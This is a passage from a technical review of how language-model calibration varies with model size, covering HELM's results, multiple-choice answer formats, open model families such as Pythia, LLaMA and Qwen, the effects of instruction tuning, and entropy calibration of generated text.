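| Microsoft and Nvidia | TNLG v2 | 6.7, 530 |

Even within these families, size may not be the only difference. Cohere did not disclose how it trained its models, and AI21 made undisclosed changes to its training procedure for the 17-billion-parameter J1. HELM also includes just one Anthropic model, which has 52 billion parameters, like the largest model in Anthropic's own study. Anthropic had trained it further with RLHF, so it could not be used to repeat that study's comparison of base models.

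The core tests cover question answering, retrieval, summarisation and text classification. The researchers measured calibration on all of them except the two summarisation tests. Prompts normally contained five solved examples, or fewer if five did not fit. The examples came from each test's training set, whereas Anthropic had drawn its examples from the test itself. The researchers used the same examples for every question in a test, and ran each test three times with different examples.

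HELM computed ECE as Anthropic had, with ten equal-count bins. Each test had at most 1,000 questions, so each bin held at most 100 answers, and chance inflates the ECE somewhat. In a bin of 100 answers, the measured accuracy is off by about 0.04 on average if the true accuracy is 0.5, and by about 0.024 if it is 0.9. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little, but many of the differences in HELM are much larger.

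The HELM researchers also measured selective classification, in which a model answers only the questions it is most confident about. One score is the accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers. Another averages the accuracy over every possible cut-off:

$$\mathrm{SCAA} = \frac1n \sum_{r=1}^{n} a_r$$

Here $a_r$ is the accuracy on the $r$ most confident answers, and SCAA stands for selective coverage-accuracy area. Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right. If the five right answers have the highest confidences, its SCAA is about 0.82, and if they have the lowest, it is about 0.18. Halving every confidence would change neither score, so SCAA depends on discrimination and not on calibration. Unlike AUROC, it also rises with accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time, with confidence unrelated to correctness, would score about 0.9, higher than a model that separates its right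 and wrong answers perfectly but is right only half the time. A larger model could therefore do better at selective classification just by answering more questions correctly.

The retrieval tests also depend on confidence. The model judged whether each passage found by a keyword search answered a query, and the researchers used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to rank the passages. The score was the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. The keyword search alone scored 19.0%. The 530-billion-parameter TNLG raised this to 22.5%, while Cohere's 52.4-billion-parameter model lowered it to 17.6%. The larger model's confidence was more useful for ranking, but the score depends only on the order of the passages, so it doesn't measure whether either model's probabilities were calibrated.

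### More accurate models were not always better calibrated

The relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the test. On OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science facts, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the ending that best continues a short passage, more accurate models were worse calibrated, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error. This surprised the HELM researchers, who regarded both as tests of common sense.

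The published HellaSwag scores show that at least some of the calibration error in the two most accurate models came from underconfidence. ECE does not show the direction of the error, but confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can contribute at most one minus the accuracy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, answered 81.5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.286. Overconfidence can explain at most 0.185 of that, so at least 0.101 must come from underconfidence. Cohere's largest model had an accuracy of 81.1% and an ECE of 0.341, of which at least 0.152 must come from underconfidence.

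Greater accuracy can worsen calibration when models are underconfident and improve it when they are overconfident. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and another 80%. If both have an average confidence of 0.5 and are underconfident in every bin, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3. If both instead have an average confidence of 0.9 and are overconfident in every bin, their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1.

This may be why the two tests gave opposite correlations, if the less accurate models on OpenBookQA were overconfident. The explanation fits less well on CivilComments, which asks whether online comments are toxic. Most models did little better than guessing on that test, and all had an ECE of at least 0.40. More accurate models had a lower ECE, as expected if the models were overconfident. But the most accurate, text-davinci-002, was right 66.8% of the time, so overconfidence alone could give it an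 ECE of at most 0.332. It must also have been underconfident about some of its answers.

The correlations also pool all families and mix base models with tuned ones. Five models could not supply the option probabilities that HellaSwag needs, the researchers ran two code models only on reasoning tests, and AI21's three models returned faulty probabilities. That leaves about 20 models for HellaSwag, several of them from the same developers. A strong correlation among them does not show that calibration worsened as accuracy rose within each family.

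### Large models with large errors

The table gives some of the errors that HELM highlights. IMDB involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, NarrativeQA consists of questions about stories, and RAFT combines 11 practical classification tasks. The last column gives the error left after subtracting the most that overconfidence could contribute, which is the least underconfidence consistent with the published scores.

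| Model | Parameters | Test | Accuracy | ECE | Minimum underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 130 billion | IMDB | 95.5% | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | IMDB | about 95% | 0.353 | about 0.30 |
| YaLM | 100 billion | IMDB | 83.6% | 0.418 | 0.254 |
| text-davinci-002 | undisclosed | HellaSwag | 81.5% | 0.286 | 0.101 |
| Cohere xlarge | 52.4 billion | HellaSwag | 81.1% | 0.341 | 0.152 |
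| Cohere xlarge | 52.4 billion | NarrativeQA | not a simple percentage | 0.06 | not known |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | RAFT | at least 78% | 0.457 | about 0.24 |

On IMDB, GLM and BLOOM were about equally accurate, but BLOOM's calibration error was almost twice as high even though it is the larger model. YaLM, with 100 billion parameters, was even more poorly calibrated. All three models are large, so size did not guarantee good calibration, even on a test where many models were right more than 90% of the time. Their training differed a lot, with BLOOM learning from 46 natural languages, GLM from English and Chinese, and YaLM from English and Russian. HELM cannot show which of these differences affected calibration.

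The underconfidence on IMDB may partly arise because the models wrote out their answers and the accuracy score ignored capital letters and punctuation. If a model splits its probability between "Positive" and "positive", both count as the same answer, but the probability of the one it writes understates its confidence in that answer. Five solved examples should make such splits less common, so they may not explain errors as large as BLOOM's.

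Cohere's model had an ECE of 0.06 on NarrativeQA and 0.341 on HellaSwag, a bigger difference than that between GLM and YaLM on IMDB. Cohere's two scores are not strictly comparable, because NarrativeQA has free-form answers and gives partial credit for overlapping words. Still, ranking models by their ECE on a single test could be very misleading.

Some of the calibration errors do fit the idea that larger models are better calibrated. GPT-J, one of the smaller models in HELM, had an ECE of 0.457 on RAFT, more than double the roughly 0.2 of other accurate models. But GPT-J comes from a different developer than those models, so this gap is no better evidence for an effect of size than the IMDB results are against one.

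AI21's three J1 models have the worst scores, but those scores are unreliable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives all three an ECE of about 0.5 or more on five question-answering tests. Elsewhere, it states that it does not report calibration for these models because AI21's service returned incorrect probabilities for answers generated at a temperature of zero, the setting for these tests. It also states that two of the three could not complete one of the five tests. The J1 scores may therefore reflect a fault in AI21's software, and they are not evidence about whether size affects calibration.

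### Three ways of asking a multiple-choice question

Anthropic had found that answer format affects calibration, so the format could also change which developer's model looks best. The HELM researchers tested this with six models and three formats. One of these, the joint format, is the lettered format from Anthropic's tests. In another, the separate format, each query contains the question followed by one option, and the model's answer is the option whose text has the highest probability.

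The separate-calibrated format adjusts these probabilities for how common each option's wording is. It divides the probability of option $a$ after question $q$ by the probability the model gives the option without the question:

$$s(a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

Suppose a model is asked which gas plants take in to make food, and it gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.02 and "carbon dioxide" 0.01. Separate scoring picks oxygen. If the probabilities without the question are 0.001 and 0.0001, dividing by them gives adjusted scores of 20 and 100, and the model picks carbon dioxide. When the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, confidence in the chosen answer is 0.67 before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. "Calibrated" here refers only to the correction for wording, which is not meant to make confidence match accuracy.

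The choice of format completely changed how two of the models compared on OpenBookQA:

| Format | OPT, 175 billion | Anthropic, 52 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate-calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% |

With letters, Anthropic's model was ahead by almost 39 points, and OPT did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. With separate scoring they were level, and with the adjustment OPT was slightly ahead. If each model used its best format, Anthropic's would be 11 points ahead, but they would no longer be compared on the same test. No single format is neutral, and the HELM researchers questioned whether using the same one for every model is fair.

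On OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, the other four models, like OPT, were generally most accurate with separate-calibrated scoring and least accurate with letters, while Anthropic's model was consistently most accurate with letters. Size cannot fully explain this difference, because OPT has more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's model. RLHF may have helped Anthropic's model follow the format, but the company's base models also handled letters well in Anthropic's study, so something else in their training may have mattered.

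These accuracies matter for calibration because a model that cannot answer by letter can still get a low ECE in the lettered format if its confidence stays close to its low accuracy. A larger model that has just learned to answer by letter could have a higher ECE while being far more useful. A trend in ECE with model size in this format can therefore partly reflect when models learn the format.

#### HellaSwag across formats

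On HellaSwag, all six models were most accurate with separate scoring and least accurate with letters. OPT's accuracy was 79.1% with separate scoring, 54.8% with separate-calibrated scoring and 30.2% with letters. Calibration error rose as accuracy fell, so the most accurate format was also the best calibrated.

This is compatible with the finding that more accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, because that finding compares different models in the same format. Suppose model A has an ECE of 0.1 with separate scoring and 0.4 with letters, and the more accurate model B has 0.3 and 0.5. Each model is better calibrated with separate scoring, but B is worse calibrated than A in both formats.

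On HellaSwag, letters gave the worst calibration even for Anthropic's model. This conflicts with a simple reading of Anthropic's study, where letters gave better calibration than full answers. The endings in HellaSwag continue a text, which is what a language model learns to predict, so it makes sense that scoring each ending directly works well. The number of solved examples also differed between OPT's HellaSwag prompts, with five in the lettered prompt and none in the separate prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letters.

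The format may also have contributed to the opposite correlations on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives HellaSwag as an example of a test suited to separate scoring, but its list of default formats leaves out both HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. If the researchers scored the two tests differently, that could explain part of the contrast.

#### Other changes to the prompt

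Small changes in wording could matter as much as the format. One prompt gave Anthropic's model an accuracy of 67.3% on a test of Google search questions with Wikipedia passages, but reduced BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%. The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. For 24 of 28 models, the median difference between the best and worst of the three runs was below 0.03.

Three of the four exceptions were GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On the same test, the largest GPT-3 had accuracies of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with three different sets of examples. Such large swings could easily change its ECE too, so HELM's results for the four GPT-3 sizes may not reliably show a trend with size.

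*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks with five variants of the prompt, and also found that the way researchers run an evaluation can change their conclusions about reliability. Standardising the prompt, as HELM did, removes one difference in how models are tested, but the resulting ranking may hold only for that prompt.

### Size predicted accuracy within families but not between them

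HELM compared the accuracy of every pair of models on every core test. Within each family, the share of comparisons a model won always rose with its size.

Across families, parameter count poorly predicted accuracy on every test. TNLG, with 530 billion parameters, came second overall, but Anthropic's model came third with a tenth as many. YaLM won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons despite having 100 billion parameters, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian. Size still mattered to some extent. The researchers reported that the ten models that won clearly more than half of their comparisons all had at least 50 billion parameters, although OpenAI had not confirmed the size of the top model, text-davinci-002.

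Some apparent effects of size came from how the models were trained. On many tests, the best accuracy reached by models up to a given size jumped at around 12 billion and 50 billion parameters. The first jump came from T0++, which its developers had trained on many tasks to follow prompts better, and the second from Anthropic's RLHF model. The researchers would have preferred training computation to size as the measure, but too few developers had published the figures.

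HELM does not include the same plots for calibration. It reports that larger models in a family are more accurate, and that more accurate models are better calibrated on OpenBookQA and worse calibrated on HellaSwag. Together, these findings do not establish how calibration changes with size within a family, because the second compares models across families and may not hold within one.

Correlations do not combine in this way across families either. If size and accuracy have a correlation $r$, and accuracy and calibration error have a correlation $s$, the correlation between size and calibration error can be anywhere between

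$$rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

With $s = 0.85$, as on HellaSwag, and a hypothetical $r$ of 0.5, the range is about −0.03 to 0.88. Larger models might be much worse calibrated on that test, or size might make no difference.

HELM's data could show more about how calibration changes with model size than its paper does. The researchers released their prompts, model outputs and scores, and noted that others could use them to study how properties besides accuracy change with scale. They also published how often each model had a higher ECE than the others, which ranks the models but doesn't show whether a larger model's ECE was lower by 0.01 or by 0.2. A proper test would compare ECE by size within the GPT-3 and Cohere families, one benchmark at a time, and leave out J1 because of its faulty probabilities.

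### Why later versions dropped calibration

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) dropped calibration from *HELM Lite*, a simpler version of HELM that covered models such as GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They did so because many newer models' APIs, the interfaces that let other software use them, did not provide probabilities. Without those, nobody outside the companies that made the models can compute ECE the way the original HELM did. *HELM Lite* also ran each test with only one set of solved examples, so it could not show how much scores varied with the choice of examples.

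HELM is unlikely to fill the gap now. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers have to ask the model for a stated confidence or estimate it from repeated answers. They can still read probabilities directly from models with public weights. These include families with several sizes, such as Llama 2, which HELM Lite tested at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

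## Open model families compared size by size

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can read the probabilities the model assigns and repeat Anthropic's comparison across model sizes. Researchers began doing this for several open families in October and November 2023. Most of their results agreed with Anthropic's, but some of that agreement is weaker than it first appears.

### Eight sizes of Pythia

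In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested eight models from Pythia, an open family built for research on training and size. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order, so differences in data cannot explain differences between sizes. Pythia's developers also published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in its training.

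The control is incomplete because each model processed about 300 billion tokens, so training computation grew with size, as it did for Anthropic's models. The smallest model processed roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Some of the published files are also faulty. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that three snapshots of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, supposedly from training steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000, contain identical parameters. Zhu and colleagues used the 1.4-billion-parameter model to study changes during training, so this fault does not affect that part of their work.

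They gave the models three tasks. In the first, they picked a random position in a held-out text from the Pile and checked whether the model's most probable token was the one that came next. The second was the same, but the token was always the first in a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, so predicting it usually took factual knowledge. Each of these two tasks had 100,000 examples. The third was MMLU in the lettered format, with five solved examples. They computed ECE with ten equal-width bins, whereas Anthropic had used equal-count bins.

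Size made little difference to calibration on next-word prediction. Every model had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest was only slightly worse than the largest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training text is so large and varied that even big models don't easily become overconfident about ordinary text. On the factual task, ECE fell much more clearly with size. Accuracy rose too, so the result doesn't show whether a larger model would be better calibrated than a smaller one with the same accuracy.

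Calibration on next-word prediction also came early in training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE soon settled at a low level while accuracy kept rising. This is possible because a model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it ignored the context and always predicted each token at its overall frequency in the language.

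Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the next-word calibration of 45 open models in a different way. They fitted a two-number correction to the probability of each model's top token on half of a set of recent web texts, then measured how much it improved predictions on the other half. The correction should help a badly calibrated model a lot. It reduced the log loss (the training penalty from earlier) by 0.0176% in a 14-million-parameter Pythia, by 0.0178% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, and by no more than 0.019% at any size in between. More flexible corrections, which could adjust all the probabilities, reduced the loss by less than 0.34% in every model.

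These tiny gains do not prove perfect calibration, because a different correction might reduce the loss further. Log loss also changes little with small gaps. Being 0.02 too confident at a confidence of 0.5 would raise the 2.8-billion-parameter model's loss by only about 0.03%. But a general overconfidence much larger than that would have shown up, so the results support the finding that size hardly matters here. Size does seem to matter in much smaller models. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained their own models to predict text one byte at a time, the gain from a flexible correction fell from 7–9 thousandths of a bit per byte at 0.8 million parameters to less than 0.4 thousandths at 170 million.

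### Falling error at chance accuracy

The MMLU results look like the best evidence for a size trend, but every model's accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. ECE fell with every increase in size across the eight models, which would happen by chance once in 40,320 times if all orderings were equally likely.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the larger models' confidences covered a narrower and lower range. That alone can produce the whole trend. Suppose a model guesses, so that 25% of its answers are right at every level of confidence. When the probabilities of the four letters add up to one, the top letter has at least 0.25, so no bin can be underconfident and the ECE is simply

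$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - 0.25\bigr) = \bar p - 0.25$$

where $\bar p$ is the average confidence. A guessing model with an average confidence of 0.45 has an ECE of 0.20, and one with an average of 0.30 has an ECE of 0.05. The second is better calibrated, but neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and both have an AUROC of 0.5. Raising the first model's temperature would have much the same effect as making it larger.

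Zhu and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. This could be right, but a test on which every model is nearly guessing cannot confirm it. A model aware of its limits would be less confident on questions it could not answer than on those it could, and these models could answer hardly any. A more mundane explanation is that small models favour one answer letter regardless of the question, and that this bias weakens with size. The results from the training snapshots are just as ambiguous. Accuracy on MMLU barely rose during training, while ECE fell until the final snapshot, when it rose. Zhu and colleagues thought this rise might be a sign of overfitting.

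### Other families and longer answers

To check their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on four more families. ECE fell steadily as size increased in Meta's LLaMA-2 and OPT and in FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5. The original LLaMA family had outliers from this trend. They concluded that factors other than size may also influence calibration, and that a firmer answer would need families with more closely spaced sizes.

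LLaMA was also uneven in a study published a month earlier. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) proposed a small added layer to improve a model's calibration, and compared eight models without it. The models wrote short phrases, sentences or paragraphs instead of choosing a letter, and GPT-4 judged which answers were right. The researchers split paragraphs into separate claims and scored each one. One of the three short-answer tests, Natural Questions (NQ), uses real Google searches. The table shows ECE on each short-answer test and simple averages for each length of answer.

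| Model | NQ | SciQ | TriviaQA | Short answers, average | Sentences, average | Paragraphs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.052 | not tested |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.059 | 0.133 | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.211 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.144 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.167 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.123 | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 0.118 | 0.181 |
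| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.169 | 0.107 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.171 | 0.094 | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.168 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.162 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 0.204 | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.211 | 0.206 | 0.222 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that larger models in the same family are generally better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on longer ones. The averages fit this, but the short-answer trend in LLaMA depends heavily on one test, TriviaQA. Without it, the 30-billion-parameter model's average would be 0.138, slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter model's 0.135. On NQ, the 30-billion-parameter model was the worst of the three. The researchers also compressed the largest LLaMA's parameters to about four bits each to fit it on a single graphics card, so it differed from the others in more than size.

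For longer answers, the trend differs between the two families. ECE on sentences rose with size in LLaMA but fell slightly in Llama 2. The trend also differs between paragraph tasks within LLaMA. From the smallest model to the largest, ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.105 on biographies but rose from 0.102 to 0.165 on descriptions of Wikipedia subjects. On a third paragraph task, the published ECE and Brier scores for LLaMA-30B and Vicuna are identical, which may be a copying error.

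Part of the difficulty is how the study measured confidence. Liu and colleagues used the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities:

$$\hat p = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\Bigr)^{1/L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. This avoids penalising long answers, since five tokens at 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.59. But an average probability per token need not match the chance that a whole sentence is true, so a rise in ECE on long answers may be due more to this measure than to the model. Later work on generated text uses other measures. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that one kind of calibration error changed only slowly with model size when models continued ordinary prose.

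#### Why GPT-2 XL did so well

GPT-2 XL, the smallest model in the table, had a lower ECE than every LLaMA and Llama 2 model on all the tests it was given, except for LLaMA-30B on TriviaQA. This suggests that size is a poor guide to calibration across families, but GPT-2 XL was almost always wrong. On NQ, only 6.2% of the more confident half of its answers were right. If the other half did no better, its overall accuracy was at most 6.2%. Its average confidence was then at most about 10.7%, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

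GPT-2 XL's low confidence was therefore justified, and Liu and colleagues note that it was rarely overconfident about its wrong answers. Small models were calibrated in the same trivial way on Anthropic's programming test, where always predicting failure was nearly enough to be well calibrated. LLaMA-30B's confidence was further from its accuracy than GPT-2 XL's, but its answers were far more useful. On NQ, 46.6% of the half it was more confident about were correct.

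#### A multilingual exception

In the XLM-R family, the larger model was less well calibrated than the smaller one, according to results in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023). The paper, which covers two families, nonetheless concludes that calibration improves with size in multilingual models. XLM-R answers a question by marking the start and end of the answer in a passage. The researchers trained two sizes, Base (125 million parameters) and Large (355 million), on English questions and tested them in several languages.

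| Test | Accuracy, Base | Accuracy, Large | ECE, Base | ECE, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, 12 languages | 54.9% | 56.0% | 0.124 | 0.216 |
| TyDiQA, 9 languages | 50.0% | 56.9% | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| MLQA, 7 languages | 39.0% | 43.9% | 0.250 | 0.269 |

The larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated on all three tests. A misprint is unlikely, because the difference has the same direction each time and the scores for Base on XQuAD and TyDiQA match those elsewhere in the paper. But in the other family, mT5, which writes out its answers, ECE on MLQA fell with size, from 0.338 at 300 million parameters to 0.297 at 580 million and 0.274 at 1.2 billion.

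XLM-R may have followed the pattern that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, where a network with more capacity became overconfident after it had learned a small training set. The English question set had only about 88,000 examples, and XLM-R trained on it for three epochs. But mT5 trained on it for five epochs without showing the same trend, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A fitted temperature reduced the Base model's ECE on XQuAD from 0.124 to 0.042, so the gap between the two sizes could also come from general overconfidence that a single temperature would correct.

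### What tuning did to LLaMA-7B

Zhu and colleagues also measured the calibration of one base model, LLaMA-7B, on their three tasks as they trained it further. They compared two sets of instructions, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 starting tasks. OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by volunteers, from which the researchers took 11,000 pairs. They cut the two sets to the same size and trained for three passes through the data.

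Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, usually more so with each additional pass through the data, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration most. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the format, but its calibration worsened with further passes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to variety, because Alpaca's responses formed dense clusters when mapped by meaning, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in style and subject matter, so the experiment does not show that synthetic data like Alpaca's is harmful in itself.

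Calibration also depended on the training method. LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones, gave better calibration than full training on all three tasks. Extra passes with LoRA often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had already trained on Alpaca, and found no significant further rise in ECE over three passes. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that its RLHF models were badly calibrated before a temperature adjustment, but the starting points may have differed, since Zhu's model had already lost much of its calibration in instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for RLHF, and LoRA had done little harm to calibration during instruction tuning. The experiment therefore can't show whether RLHF is harmless or whether LoRA limited the damage. The preference data also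 came from GPT-4's rankings of the responses rather than from people.

Vicuna, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, is further evidence that tuning can harm calibration. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, its ECE was higher than LLaMA-13B's on seven of the eight tasks, and its short-answer average was 0.211, compared with 0.124 for LLaMA-13B. That difference is more than three times the gap between LLaMA's smallest and largest models, so tuning could easily hide an effect of size. The Vicuna and LLaMA-7B experiments each involve only one size, so they do not show whether tuning harms larger models less.

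### Base models in 2026

Later models do well on MMLU, which removes the main problem with the Pythia result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested two sizes from each of three recent families. It measured confidence from the answer letters and with P(True), asking about each of the four options in turn. The table covers only the base models.

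| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | Brier, letters | ECE, P(True) | Brier, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
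| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

With letters, ECE fell slightly with size in Llama and Qwen and rose by two thirds in Gemma. With P(True), it also fell in Llama and Qwen and rose in Gemma, but Llama improved much more than with letters. The scores count all four options, not just the top one, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's or with those of Zhu and colleagues. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and a difference as small as Qwen's 0.003 with letters could easily be chance.

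The Qwen pair is also a doubtful test of size, because the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 is a sparse model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model it is compared with. Llama 3.1 is therefore the only clear case in this study where a larger model of the same design was better calibrated.

Gemma's result may partly reflect the answer format. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) left the 27-billion-parameter Gemma base model out of its letter test because the model gave the letters almost no probability, even with solved examples in the prompt. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the model chose the right letter 73% of the time, so the letters' relative probabilities still carried information. But they may be a poor measure of the model's confidence when it gives most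 of its probability to other text.

The smaller Gemma's low ECE is also less impressive than it looks. A model that gave every option a confidence of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of

$$\tfrac14\bigl(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2\bigr) = 0.1875$$

With P(True), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma had the lowest ECE of all six models, 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 was no better than this constant's. With letters, its Brier score was worse than the constant's. With both methods, the larger Gemma had a higher ECE but a better Brier score, mostly because it was better at picking out the right answers.

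As of late 2026, ECE on multiple-choice tests falls with size in most of the open families that researchers have compared. Size predicts calibration much less well between families. When answering with letters, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 was better calibrated than both the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

The evidence from recent models is still thin because it covers only two sizes per family, and ECE would be lower in the larger model half the time by chance. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which studies generated answers, however, included seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Running all seven on MMLU, and reporting AUROC and Brier scores alongside ECE, would repeat the Pythia experiment with models that can answer the questions.

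## Generated text: calibration of word choice and of meaning

A multiple-choice test checks a model's confidence in one item from a list. When a model writes freely, its probabilities could be calibrated in at least two other ways. They could match the words that people write, or they could match how often the model's answers are right, however it words them. Two studies from November 2025 each examined one of these, and in both, size mattered less than it does on most multiple-choice tests. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* reports that base models are too uncertain when they write at length, and that this improves very slowly with size for ordinary prose. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models, including models with under a billion parameters, are well calibrated about the meaning of short answers.

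### Entropy calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If it gives each of them 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. Log loss uses the logarithms of the same probabilities but weights them by how often people write each token. If people choose the first token 90% of the time, the model that gives it 0.9 has an average log loss of 0.33, equal to its entropy. If they choose it only 80% of the time, the loss is 0.54, and the model is overconfident.

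A model is entropy calibrated if the two quantities match over whole texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(y)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model, $\hat y$ is a text that the model writes, and $y$ is a text that a person writes after the same opening. The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss. The calibration error is the difference between them, divided by the number of tokens. Only the averages have to match, so a model could have zero calibration error while being too certain about some texts and too uncertain about others. The measure also doesn't assess whether the text is true.

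A model can have good next-word calibration on human text even if its entropy on text it generates doesn't match its loss on human text. Each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next one, so an odd choice can make everything after it harder to predict. Suppose that after 500 tokens of human writing, the model still gives the two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and its loss is still 0.33. After 500 tokens of its own writing, which has wandered off the subject, it gives them 0.5 each. Its entropy is then 0.69, so the error is about 0.37, even though the model predicts human text as well as before.

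*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this comparison and found that the entropy of generated text rose sharply as the text got longer. The 2025 study tested whether entropy rises less in larger models.

### Size helps with code more than with prose

The study covers 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (four sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion), Llama 2 (three sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion) and Pythia (five sizes from 410 million to 12 billion). Each model continued Wikipedia passages (WikiText), stories people wrote from Reddit prompts (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). It started from 128 tokens of human text and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind of text.

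The models' entropy was much higher than their log loss, and the gap grew as the texts got longer. On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly. The models were therefore underconfident, which affected the quality of their writing. One low-entropy passage from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was a numbered list of storm names, and a very high-entropy one was a jumble of symbols and fragments of code. The best passages had entropy between these two extremes.

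To measure the effect of size, the researchers fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to $N^b$ for a model with $N$ parameters. If $b$ is 0, size makes no difference, and the more negative $b$ is, the faster the error falls as models grow. The table compares their approximate fitted exponents with the values their theory predicts.

| Text | Predicted | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
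|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | +0.089 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | −0.10 | 0.0 | −0.13 |
| CodeContests | −0.33 | −0.2 | −0.35 |

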